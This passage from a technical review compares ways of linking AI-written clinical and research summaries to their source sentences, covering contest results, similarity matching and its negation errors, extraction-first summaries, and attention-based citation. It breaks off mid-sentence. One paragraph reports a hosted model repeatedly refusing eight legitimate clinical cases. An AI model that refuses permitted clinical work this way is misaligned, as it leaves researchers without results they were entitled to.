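Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to decide whether each sentence in an abstract was relevant to each aspect. This raised its F-score for citations from 58.4 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 70.3, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 72.4 without this training. Training on 400 abstracts was enough for the smaller model to overtake much larger ones, though those larger models are now old. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an average abstract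 of ten sentences needs about 70 separate decisions.

The system also scored higher for citations when it chose the sentences before writing the summary (74.8) than when it wrote the summary first and looked for the sentences afterwards (64.1). Part of this gap may come from the summaries themselves, because a citation counts only if it supports the system's own summary. Still, a company that writes its own summaries could save the sentences it started from, while a tool that checks someone else's summary has to search for them afterwards.

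The newest results come from ArchEHR-QA, a contest on answering patients' questions from hospital records. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the 2025 round. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the 2026 data consist of 167 cases, 20 of them available for development. Each case has a patient's question, numbered sentences from the record, and a clinician's answer with links to the evidence.

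One of the 2026 tasks closely resembles checking a summary. The system receives the clinician's answer and has to link each sentence to the sentences in the record that support it. Some sentences should get no link. In one case, a patient asks about dizziness, and the clinician explains from general knowledge that migraine can cause vertigo, which the record never mentions.

Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, won this task by prompting existing models without training any. Several other teams took different approaches:

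- Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, ran GPT-5.2 five times on each case and kept the links that appeared at least three times.
- Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had GPT-4.1 propose links and then review them, which took 15 to 25 calls per case.
- Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, kept all the data on local Apple computers, mostly a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory.
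- AL-Smadi (2026), in *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, trained a small cross-encoder on the 20 development cases and combined it with two keyword methods.

| Team | Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonker and colleagues | Prompted language models | 88.0 | 75.9 | 81.5 |
| Arvan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, five votes | 83.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Majeedi and colleagues | GPT-4.1, several stages | 84.3 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
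| Yurt and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B, run locally | 79.7 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| AL-Smadi | Cross-encoder and keywords | 67.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| AL-Smadi | Cross-encoder alone | 85.5 | 47.2 | 60.8 |
| Yurt and colleagues | Embedding model, run locally | 52.4 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| Yurt and colleagues | ClinicalBERT | 6.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Some teams describe a test set of 100 cases and others one of 147, so small differences in this table mean little. The gap between the large models and the small trained ones is too wide for the different test sets to explain. AL-Smadi concludes that 20 cases are too few to learn from. His combined score may be slightly too high, because he weighted the three methods using feedback from the leaderboard.

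ClinicalBERT's 8.3 probably reflects a data error. Yurt and colleagues also scored a trivial method that links every sentence in the record to every sentence in the answer. This should find all the correct links, but they report a recall of only 75.1% on the development cases. On the same cases, Qwen scored 25.7 and Arvan and colleagues scored 86.0. If the labels were misaligned with the text, a model trained on them would have learned very little. Yurt and colleagues instead suggest that the development and test cases differ.

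In another, harder 2026 task, systems had to find evidence for the patient's question without seeing the answer. Majeedi and colleagues had the best F-score, 63.7, and the next five teams were within three points. The linking task is the better guide to checking summaries because a summary sentence, like an answer sentence, names the drug or test to look for.

### Training a small model on synthetic records

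Kovács and colleagues faced the same shortage of labelled cases in 2025. They had Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, write 3,915 fictional records with questions and relevance labels. They then trained a clinical version of ModernBERT, a much smaller model, on the resulting 58,000 examples. On the development cases, ModernBERT had an F-score of 0.61 and Gemma had 0.63. ModernBERT found more of the evidence, with a recall of 0.91 against 0.73, but it also selected more irrelevant sentences.

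The contest's overall score, which also covers answer quality, was almost the same for the two versions (41.85 and 42.01). Public question-answering data had transferred poorly in earlier attempts, so the examples apparently needed to resemble the task.

Yurt and colleagues had less success training on 200 synthetic cases, which contained 1,818 sentences. Their model scored 44.4 at finding evidence for patients' questions, while selecting every sentence scored 44.1 on the development cases. The two teams' methods differ in other ways, but a small extractor seems to need thousands of varied examples.

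### Choosing between them

A team with only a few dozen labelled examples is better off using a language model that returns sentence numbers. TracSum suggests that training a mid-sized language model becomes worthwhile with several hundred examples. With thousands, labelled by people or by a stronger model, a small encoder can match a language model on the kind of text it was trained on. It may be less accurate on other kinds, so a hospital that adds a new specialty would need to test it again.

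Privacy used to be a strong argument for small extractors, because a hospital could run them on its own machines. But Qwen3.5-35B, which scored within seven points of the contest winner, now runs on a laptop. Local models also avoid a problem Arvan and colleagues had with a hosted model. Across their experiments, the provider's content filter caused empty responses in 11 cases, and the model persistently refused 8 cases with sensitive clinical content. Retrying usually got past the filter but not the refusals.

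Response time matters less than it used to. The language models in the ACL test took between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds per passage, which most reviewers would tolerate. The small trained models took under half a second on an ordinary processor, but Recski and colleagues do not specify the hardware behind the language models, so the times are not directly comparable. To link a 27-sentence note to its transcript, a small model would have to process the transcript once per sentence, which would take about 13 seconds at that speed, or more if the transcript is longer than the test passages. A language model can link all the sentences in one call. Several contest teams did this with short answers.

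Price matters mainly at large volumes. Acharya and colleagues paid about 4 cents per call to have Gemini 2.5 Pro read a research paper, which is usually longer than a visit transcript. At that rate, a clinician with twenty visits a day would pay 80 cents a day for one call per note. A company with a million visits would pay $40,000, or $200,000 if it called the model five times per note and took a vote, as Arvan and colleagues did. A small encoder would probably be much cheaper at that scale, although none of these teams published its cost per query.

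A company like Abridge, which has many human-labelled examples, is in the best position to keep a small extractor. None of the 2026 tests used conversations between doctors and patients, so the company would have to run a current language model on its own transcripts to find out whether the small extractor is still more accurate.

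## Linking summaries of long patient records to their notes

A patient's record can hold hundreds or thousands of notes, and a clinician often reads a summary of it before meeting the patient. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* that a clinician who hasn't met the patient may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a mistake.

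Software can match each summary sentence to the record after a model has written the summary, as Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect interface does. Alternatively, it can extract facts from the notes first and have the model write from those, as in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025).

### Click-to-inspect

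Click-to-inspect comes from Abstractive Health, a company in New York. When a clinician clicks a summary sentence, the interface opens the note it came from, scrolls to the closest sentence and highlights it.

To find that sentence, the software splits the note at line breaks, bullet points and sentence endings. A dual encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each piece into a vector and does the same for the summary sentence. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the summary vector a and each note vector b:

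cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two vectors, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The note sentence with the highest score becomes the evidence.

The software labels the link "verified" if that score is 0.70 or more and "unverified" if it is lower, though the clinician can still click an unverified link. The company chose 0.70 after clinicians reviewed the quality of the matches, and Parambath and colleagues say they did not formally validate this threshold.

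Click-to-inspect searches only one note for the source sentence, because the summarisation program records which note each summary sentence came from. At 15 words per sentence, a 1,000-word note would contain about 67 sentences, while the median emergency chart of 2022 would contain about 3,900.

### Why similarity is not support

Suppose the summary says "chest pain" and the note says "no chest pain". A very simple encoder could count how often "no", "chest" and "pain" occur in each phrase, which gives the vectors (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their similarity is

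2 ÷ (√2 × √3) ≈ 0.82

This similarity is well above 0.70, although the phrases contradict each other. Longer sentences make the problem worse. If a sentence has n different words and a copy adds only the word "no", their similarity is √(n ÷ (n + 1)), which is 0.98 for 20 words.

Trained encoders do more than count words, but many still handle negation badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave several encoders a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated copy. The encoder in click-to-inspect rated the paraphrase closer to the original than the negated copy was in only 71% of cases. On a harder test, which mixed negation with antonyms and offered three options, it was right 31% of the time, slightly below chance. The best of the newer encoders reached 82%, so replacing the click-to-inspect encoder would help.

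Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared the same encoder with one trained on medical text. These are some of their examples:

| Pair of phrases | Same meaning? | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Medical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | No | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | No | 0.56 | 0.97 |
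| Bladder / Head-and-neck | No | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Yes | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | Yes | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Stage II cancer / Stage 2 cancer | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 |

At a threshold of 0.70, all-mpnet-base-v2 would verify the contradictory statements about a tumour and leave two correct matches unverified. The abbreviation matters because click-to-inspect does not expand abbreviations before comparing sentences. The medical encoder recognises the abbreviation, but it would verify all six pairs. Changing the threshold would not fix either encoder, because each scores at least one contradictory pair higher than a pair with the same meaning. Spaanderman and colleagues chose these phrases to illustrate particular problems, so the examples do not show how often errors occur in full sentences.

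A contradictory line is still useful evidence, so the interface is right to show it. But calling the match verified is a mistake, because the software has only found a similar sentence. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* treats support as a separate judgement from similarity. Its 2026 prompt instructs a language model to check details such as negation, quantities and dates, and includes the warning "This is not a semantic-similarity task."

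A similarity score carries some information about support. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took clinical summaries by two language models and used a smaller encoder to calculate each sentence's highest similarity to any part of the source. A randomly chosen supported sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one about 70% of the time for one model and 76% for the other, where chance is 50%. The score could help a reviewer decide what to check first, but it is far too weak to justify calling a sentence "verified".

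It is unclear whether clinicians in the click-to-inspect study saw this label. They praised the absence of confidence indicators, which suggests that the label was at least not prominent.

### A usability test with 46 clinicians

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface from November 2023 to January 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The 46 participants included medical students, residents and fully qualified physicians. In video calls of about 30 minutes, the participants used summaries of two fictional charts. One chart described an ankle injury in an emergency department, and the other covered several years of outpatient care.

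Participants gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54). Twenty-two rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9 or 10 out of 10, and six rated it at 6 or lower. One participant said that finding the source of a statement normally meant scrolling through the whole note.

These results are good evidence that clinicians find the interface easy to use. The study did not measure time, the accuracy of checks or the detection of errors, so it does not show whether the interface makes checking faster or more accurate. Clinicians' feedback had also helped refine the summaries before the test, so participants may have come across few mistakes.

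Participants said a single highlighted passage was enough for checking. However, the notes were fictional, written and reviewed by board-certified clinicians, and real notes may be messier.

All three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, and two of them co-founded it. The participants were volunteers who each received a $25 gift card, and people who volunteer to try such a tool may like it more than most clinicians would.

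### Extracting the facts before writing

Verma and colleagues used records from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. They wrote summaries for physicians admitting patients with heart failure, a chronic condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

The team began with a list of 20 items that such a physician needs to know. The list includes the type of heart failure, past procedures, the dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and the patient's "dry weight", or weight without that fluid. For each patient, the software then selected recent notes of a few kinds, such as the latest discharge summary, outpatient visit and heart ultrasound report. GPT-4o produced the summary in two steps, with a sorting step in between:

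1. GPT-4o read each note and extracted whatever it contained about the items on the list.
2. The software grouped the answers and kept the type and date of the note behind each one.
3. GPT-4o wrote a summary from the grouped answers, pointed out conflicts between notes and added references at the end.

Suppose a discharge summary from March gives a dry weight of 82 kg and a clinic note from June gives 79 kg. The writing step receives both weights with their dates, so the summary can report the change or flag a disagreement. With four notes and 20 items, the writing step would receive up to 80 such answers, far less text than the notes themselves.

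The references give a note's type and date but don't point to the passage within it. A physician who doubts the 79 kg figure knows to open the June note but still has to search it.

### Eight physicians, eight patients

To test the summaries, Verma and colleagues asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of the same eight patients. Each physician had only the record for half of the patients, and both the record and the summary for the other half.

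| | Summary and record | Record alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes | 0.46 |
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.42 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The accuracy gap was about a quarter of one question per patient, and the time saved was 51 seconds. If the roughly 60 reviews are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the time difference runs from 2.8 minutes faster with the summary to 1.1 minutes slower, so the study could easily have missed a useful saving. Practice reduced review time more than the summary did, from an average of 12.50 minutes on a physician's first patient to 8.57 on the last.

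The study also says little about the references. Every summary had them, so there was no comparison with summaries that lacked them.

### Results by how much physicians used the summary

In Verma and colleagues' study, physicians who had the summaries also noted, for each answer, whether they had consulted the record. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions, and the more they did so, the faster they tended to finish (a rank correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Answers from the summary were correct 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for answers from the record.

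The abstract reports these last two figures as accuracy "with summaries" and "without", so they are easy to mistake for the main result. In the comparison the study was designed to make, physicians with access to summaries scored slightly lower, at 86.7% against 88.1%.

The usage results are correlational, because physicians chose when to rely on the summary. One physician described summaries with "NA" in several fields, including the type of heart failure for a patient who had it, and then used the record more for that patient. A poor summary or a confusing chart could therefore cause both low use of the summary and a slow review. The statistical model does not rule this out, because it adjusted for the physician and the order of the cases but not for the patient.

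How often physicians relied on the summary alone also depended on the question. They did so for 82.7% of answers about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that confirming something is in a summary is easier than trusting that an item missing from the summary is also missing from the record. References to the notes are little help with missing items.

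All eight physicians said they would be likely or very likely to use the summaries, and seven expected to save time. They liked having references but disliked scrolling to the end of the summary to read them. One wanted to hover over a footnote and see which note it referred to. Verma and colleagues propose clickable links to the notes as a next step. Click-to-inspect already offers this and also highlights a sentence.

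### How long the links take

Neither team reports how long its links take to produce, but cosine matching should be almost instant. Each all-mpnet-base-v2 vector has 768 numbers, so comparing a summary sentence with 67 note sentences takes only about 51,000 multiplications.

Extracting evidence first means the references are ready when the reader wants them, but the model has to process every selected note before it can write. Old notes rarely change, so a hospital could process them in advance, store the answers extracted from them, and process only the new notes when the patient returns. It would have to process the old notes again if the list of questions changed.

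Clinicians are more likely to notice the wait for the summary than the wait for a link. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego who tested a summary tool built into their record system (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*). Three comments were about slow summaries, and one physician reported waiting 35 seconds.

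### Sentences that combine several passages

Click-to-inspect shows one sentence from one note. The sentence about ibuprofen and heartburn in the worked example needs three utterances as evidence, so this design could display at most one of them. Changes over time are one of the main reasons to summarise a long record, but Abstractive Health's program never combines notes within a summary sentence. For example, it could not report that ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, fell from 55% in 2019 to 35% in 2023 unless a single note gave both figures.

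A system that finds supporting passages after the summary is written does not need this limit. In *LCDS* (2025), a system for hospital discharge summaries, GPT-4o returns the identifiers of all the record sentences that support a summary sentence, and the interface highlights those record sentences when the user clicks. Other tools link each phrase to its own passage or use keywords to retrieve several passages.

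The heart-failure summaries can combine notes and list them all, but a physician may then have to search several whole notes. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system for summarising groups of news articles that avoids this problem. A language model extracts each fact with an exact quotation, and ordinary software finds the quotation in the article. The system then merges equivalent facts from different articles and keeps all their locations. Every summary sentence must cite the facts behind it, which link it to exact passages in one or more articles.

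With this approach, the links recovered 64% of the evidence when it was spread over several articles, up from 38%. People also checked each claim 3.4 times as fast. These results come from news, where several articles often report the same event. A patient's notes may be harder to merge because the facts change from one visit to the next.

### Does extracting first make the links more accurate?

A similarity score measures how much two sentences resemble each other. *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (2024) points out that the score makes no use of the model that wrote the summary, so the most similar sentence may not be the one the model drew on. Tracking sources while the model writes the summary should be more accurate, but the evidence is mixed.

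Guan compared two versions of the same system, one that attached links to the notes while writing the summary and one that added them afterwards. Attaching the links during writing guaranteed that every sentence had one, but did not make them more accurate. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, got better citations for medical abstracts when their system chose the evidence first, though differences between the summaries may explain part of that gain.

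Yan and colleagues found a much larger difference. Recording which source sentences a language model attended to while writing clinical summaries gave F-scores of 88 to 97. Matching vectors afterwards gave 32 to 40, not much better than the 27 to 31 of random choice. But they matched using the writing model's own input vectors and CLIP, a model built to match images with captions. A specialised sentence encoder like the one in click-to-inspect would probably do better. The correct answers used for scoring also came from another language model, with only a small manual check.

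### Errors that the reader may not see

Each design can hide mistakes. Suppose a note contains the lines "Chest pain on exertion last spring" and "No chest pain since the stent", and the summary says "Chest pain on exertion". Click-to-inspect would probably highlight the first line and score the match high enough to count as verified. The second line shows that the summary is out of date, but the reader would have no reason to look for it.

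A mistake in the extraction step carries over into the summary. If GPT-4o misreads a diuretic dose, the writing step cannot correct it, because that step receives the extracted answers and not the note. The reference still leads to a real note, which can make the wrong dose look well sourced. If GPT-4o misses the dose, the physician may see "NA" and not know whether the record lacks the information or the software failed to find it.

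Guan notes that his system guarantees a link, but not that the linked passage supports the summary. The extracted fact can misrepresent the passage, the software can locate the wrong copy of a repeated quotation, and the merging step can treat different facts as the same. A physician in the heart-failure study said the facts in one summary were "completely wrong", although it had references like the others.

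Storing an exact quotation with each extracted answer would make some of these errors easier to catch. Readers could then open the relevant passage from a heart-failure summary, as they can with click-to-inspect, and the summary could still combine several notes. They could compare the dose in the summary with the dose in the quotation without searching the note.

This would not help with omissions. In the San Diego test, physicians' comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. Kahl and colleagues note that missing information is harder to detect, so 46 may be an undercount. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly on length. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which is about a tenth of the median emergency chart. Current models accept far more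 text, but some of the missing facts were in notes the model had been given.

Extraction from a fixed list adds another risk because the summary omits anything the list does not cover. One physician in the heart-failure study wanted to know about other conditions, such as bleeding problems, that could complicate treatment. The software also skipped emergency department notes and documents from other hospital systems. A physician could check every reference in such a summary, find them all correct, and still miss a serious bleed that another hospital had treated.

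## Finding the source of a single phrase

One sentence in a summary can combine facts from several places. Suppose a summary says "Warfarin 5 mg daily since the March admission." The drug might come from a medication list, the dose from a clinic letter and the date from a discharge summary. If a tool highlighted all three passages, a reviewer who doubted only the dose would still have to search them for it. If the reviewer could select "5 mg" alone, the tool could show just the line from the clinic letter.

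### Highlighting the words in doubt

Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, let the reader choose what to check. The reader highlights part of the output, from a single word to the whole text, and the system returns the source spans that support it. If o is the whole output, o₁ to oₙ are the highlighted pieces and s₁ to sₘ are the source spans, a correct result satisfies

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ ⊨ I(o₁, …, oₙ | o)

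The right-hand side is what the highlighted words mean in the context of the whole output, and ⊨ means that the joined spans support it. The spans should contain as little other text as possible.

Short phrases often depend on the surrounding text for their meaning. If "dose raised to 5 mg" appears in the sentence after the one that names warfarin, a search for "5 mg" alone could return a line about another drug. So before the search, a language model rewrites the highlighted phrase as a standalone statement, such as "The warfarin dose is now 5 mg."

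Hirsch and colleagues then compare two ways of finding the spans. The first prompts a language model to copy the supporting passages. If a copy does not match the source, software looks for the closest match, and if that fails, it repeats the prompt up to five times. The second uses hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes internally for each token, and picks the source tokens whose vectors are most similar to those of the highlighted words.

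In the experiments, software rather than readers chose the highlights. GPT-4o split each output sentence into facts, 2.6 on average, and a program matched each fact to the words that expressed it. The outputs were summaries of groups of news articles and long answers to questions.

### Choosing the spans before writing

The search is easier if the model recorded some of its sources while writing. Hirsch and colleagues tried three ways of writing. In the first, the model records no sources, so the system has to search every source document. In the second, called ALCE, the model ends each sentence with the number of a document. The third is Attribute First, which Slobodkin and colleagues developed in 2024. The model selects spans from the source, then writes only from those spans, so each sentence comes with a short list of exact passages.

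An automatic checker judged whether the displayed text supported each fact, read in context. The table gives the share of facts supported and, in brackets, the average length of the displayed text, leaving out common words such as "the":

| Output and writing method | Text linked at the start | Narrowed by prompting | Narrowed by hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no record | 84.5% (1,682 words) | 49.7% (32) | 13.1% (28) |
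| Summaries, ALCE | 74.8% (979) | 44.3% (42) | 10.2% (30) |
| Summaries, Attribute First | 58.0% (33) | 42.4% (15) | 13.2% (12) |
| Answers, no record | 71.0% (4,637) | 65.4% (38) | 18.0% (25) |
| Answers, ALCE | 55.6% (2,346) | 52.8% (42) | 12.8% (27) |
| Answers, Attribute First | 83.9% (43) | 69.6% (17) | 37.8% (14) |

Prompting greatly shortens the text, but for summaries it finds adequate support only about half the time. Some failures are unavoidable because even the complete articles support only 84.5% of the facts. A span that contradicts the highlighted phrase also counts as a failure here, although a reviewer would want to see it.

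Attribute First does badly on summaries because the selected spans often lack context. A span such as "I take that morning and night" gives a dose schedule without naming the drug, and narrowing the span cannot supply the name. Hirsch and colleagues also checked 20 examples of each kind by hand, for prompting and for the methods with no record and with Attribute First. When prompting narrowed the sources of ordinary summaries, they found support for only 39.0% of the facts. For answers written with Attribute First, they judged that the original spans supported 53.6% of the facts, compared with 83.9% according to the automatic checker. The automatic scores for that method may therefore be much too high.

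Choosing spans first costs more at the start and less later. It lengthens the prompts for writing by 90%, but each later query needs a prompt only about a tenth as long. If S is the amount of text that the model reads to write an ordinary summary, and each query on that summary also requires S, the totals after q queries are roughly

ordinary writing: S × (1 + q)

Attribute First: S × (1.9 + 0.1q)

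The two are equal after a single query. These figures exclude the call that rewrites the highlight, and Hirsch and colleagues report no response times.

They also used human-labelled news summaries to estimate how much source text a reader has to read. Checking one fact means reading 128 characters if the link points to the exact spans for that fact, 231 if it points to the spans for the whole summary sentence, and 485 if it points to complete source sentences. They report that single-fact links save 54%, but 128 is 45% less than 231. These links save reading when a reviewer doubts one detail, but may save nothing when a reviewer checks everything. With 2.6 facts in a sentence, checking each one separately would take about 333 characters, more than the 231 needed for the sentence as a whole.

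### Links for every phrase in advance

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) prepares the links in advance. GPT-4 writes a summary, splits it into the smallest claims it can, and matches each claim to a passage in the source. The summary and the source appear side by side, with the linked claims in light blue. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and its passage turn a deeper blue. Pointing at the passage highlights the claim, and holding down a key shows every part of the source that the summary covers.

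An unlinked phrase can be a warning, since GPT-4 may have found nothing in the source to match it. Experts who reviewed 159 links from ten medical notes found only 129 completely correct. In another 18, the claim differed slightly in meaning from the passage, as when "sore throat and cough" was linked to "rhinopharyngitis", which does not always cause both. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary contained an error. Correcting a summary and its links took an expert 10 to 25 minutes, which is far too long for routine use, even though a typical summary had 150 words and a typical source only 300.

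The user study measured how accurately and quickly people answered questions about medical notes. The 20 people who completed it were mostly members of a patient and family advisory council, not clinicians. Each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about notes with expert-checked summaries. They had the links for two questions in each set. An answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked every right option out of five, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

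| Summaries | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
| Containing errors | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Checked by experts | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The difference is very large for summaries with errors, but the smaller difference for checked summaries is not statistically significant. On the summaries with errors, participants averaged 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without, and they saved about as much time on the others. Their confidence was similar with and without links, so people who missed seven errors in eight felt about as sure as people who missed three in ten.

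Those questions were designed to direct readers to the part of the summary that was wrong. A clinician signing a note has no such question and would have to decide on their own to check the faulty phrase. The study also did not compare phrase links with sentence links, so the benefit may come from having links of any kind.

### From attention weights to a displayed source

LAQuer and Traceable Text both need extra calls to a language model. A system can avoid these calls by using the attention weights of the model that wrote the summary to find a phrase's source. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. Whenever the model writes a token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, including those of the source. The model already computes these weights as it writes the summary, so software only has to record them.

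Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite-While-You-Generate*, do this for summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. Their system works as follows:

1. The software splits the source into sentences and records which sentence each source token belongs to.
2. For each token that the model writes, the software averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, which leaves one weight per source token.
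3. It takes the three source tokens with the largest weights. The source sentence that contains most of them becomes the source of the written token.
4. For each summary sentence, it counts how many of the written tokens have each source sentence as their source. It keeps any source sentence with at least 16% of them.
5. The interface displays the remaining source sentences as citations.

The note in the worked example is "Heartburn from twice-daily ibuprofen; switch to paracetamol." When the model writes "paracetamol", the three largest weights might fall on "take" and "paracetamol" in utterance 9 and on "ibuprofen" in utterance 5. Utterance 9 has two of the three, so it becomes the source of that token. Suppose the whole sentence has 12 tokens, of which four go to utterance 4, three to utterance 5, four to utterance 9 and one to utterance 6, which is about the sister's heartburn. Utterance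 6 is excluded because it has only 8% of the tokens, leaving utterances 4, 5 and 9 as the correct evidence.

The vote in step 3 is essential. When Yan and colleagues used only the largest weight, the F-score fell from about 76 to about 12, possibly because the largest weight often falls on a token with little meaning, such as a punctuation mark.

The 16% rule removes noise, but it can also remove the source of a short phrase. In a summary sentence of 25 tokens, a source must account for at least four tokens to be cited. A dose such as "5 mg" has only two or three, so if nothing else in the sentence comes from the clinic letter, the rule drops the letter from the citations. A tool for single phrases could count only the tokens that the reviewer highlighted, because step 3 has already given each one a source. Yan and colleagues tested only whole sentences.

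They compared their method with a sentence encoder that matches summary and source sentences afterwards, and with asking the writing model to name its own sources. The test contained 256 text-only examples. An exact match means that the system found all the correct source sentences and no others:

| Writing model | Method | F-score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention | 76.3 | 58.7% |
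| Qwen2.5-VL | Sentence encoder | 72.1 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Asking the model | 40.1 | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Attention | 62.3 | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Sentence encoder | 63.9 | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Asking the model | 42.6 | 23.5% |

Attention is clearly better for Qwen. For LLaVA-NeXT, the sentence encoder has a slightly higher F-score, and asking the model gives about as many exact matches. A suitable sentence encoder removes most of the lead that attention had in the same group's *From Attribution to Abstention*.

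The scores are also probably somewhat higher than they would be on new examples, because Yan and colleagues used the test examples to choose the 16% threshold and the number of tokens. Another language model supplied the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with that model's reading of the text.

### How much time attention adds

Yan and colleagues do not report the latency of their clinical system. It needs no second model or extra run, but it does add some time. Most software computes attention with fast routines that never write out the full set of weights, while the clinical system has to use a slower routine that does.

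Software can keep storage small by averaging the attention weights as the model writes. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads produces 784 sets of weights for every token it writes. For a source of 2,000 tokens and a summary of 300, that is about 470 million numbers, or 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. Averaging the sets leaves 600,000 numbers, or 1.2 megabytes.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a related method, which runs a finished answer through a language model together with the question and the source document, without generating any text. This took 2.16 seconds per answer on one GPU, compared with 15.67 seconds for prompting the same model to write out the evidence. The prompted model ran without the software that companies normally use to speed up generation, so the gap might be smaller in practice.

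Tran and colleagues use only eight attention heads. To choose them, they took 90 examples with known evidence and replaced that evidence with material from another document. A useful head then attends much less to the same position, which shows that it responds to the content rather than its position.

On text evidence, the attention method had an F-score of 59.6, compared with 48.5 for prompting and 76.4 for MAVIS, which numbers the paragraphs and has the same model cite them by number. The attention method did better on images, its main purpose. It displays a fixed stretch of 144 tokens, or roughly 110 words, which takes a person nearly half a minute to read. For a single phrase in a text document, that reading time matters more than the two seconds of machine time.

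*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, reports much better results from a single head. The method uses the head whose attention most often falls on the right source sentence in 200 practice examples. With Qwen2.5-7B, its F-score for citations was 82.7, compared with 65.8 for matching sentences afterwards and 23.3 for asking the model to cite. Averaging the ten best heads lowered the score to 81.2.

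The method also gives no citation when attention is too diffuse. If Aⱼ is the share of attention on source sentence j, and there are M source sentences, it calculates

score = largest Aⱼ − H ÷ log M, where H = −Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

The second term is 1 when attention is perfectly even and 0 when one sentence receives all of it. With 100 source sentences and even attention, the score is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, which is below the threshold of −0.7, so no citation appears. If one sentence receives 80% of the attention and the other 99 share the remaining 20% evenly, the score is about 0.49 and the citation appears.

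These results deserve caution, because the submission's limitations section describes a different research project. They also seem to conflict with LAQuer, where the spans found using hidden states supported as few as 10% of facts. But that method compares how similar two tokens' vectors are instead of using attention, which records the tokens the model drew on. The facts highlighted in LAQuer are also harder to trace to a source than whole clauses.

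### Removing passages to see what changes

Heavy attention to a passage does not prove that the passage affected the summary. A more direct test is to hide the passage and see whether the model would still have been likely to write the same words. This method, leave-one-out, hides one passage at a time. For a summary sentence y and a source x, the effect of passage i is

effect(i) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without i)

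The model recalculates the probability of the existing sentence with a passage hidden, without writing anything new. A large drop means that the sentence depended on that passage. A transcript of 150 utterances needs 151 runs, one with the full transcript and one for each hidden utterance. The same runs can serve every sentence in the note.

Repetition causes a problem for leave-one-out. If the doctor recommends paracetamol twice, hiding either utterance leaves the other in place, so both appear unimportant. ContextCite hides random groups of passages instead, and some of those groups include both utterances. It then fits a formula that predicts the probability from which passages remain:

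log P(y) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is hidden, and each w estimates how much that passage matters. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, so ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are passages.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, compared both methods with attention. OmniTrace averages the heads in the last third of the layers and adds up the attention that each passage receives. One test used 400 questions, each with 15 passages and images from a long document. The effect below is how much further the log-probability per token fell when the researchers hid a method's top two items instead of two random ones. Ranking accuracy is the chance that an item people had marked as evidence ranks above one they had not:

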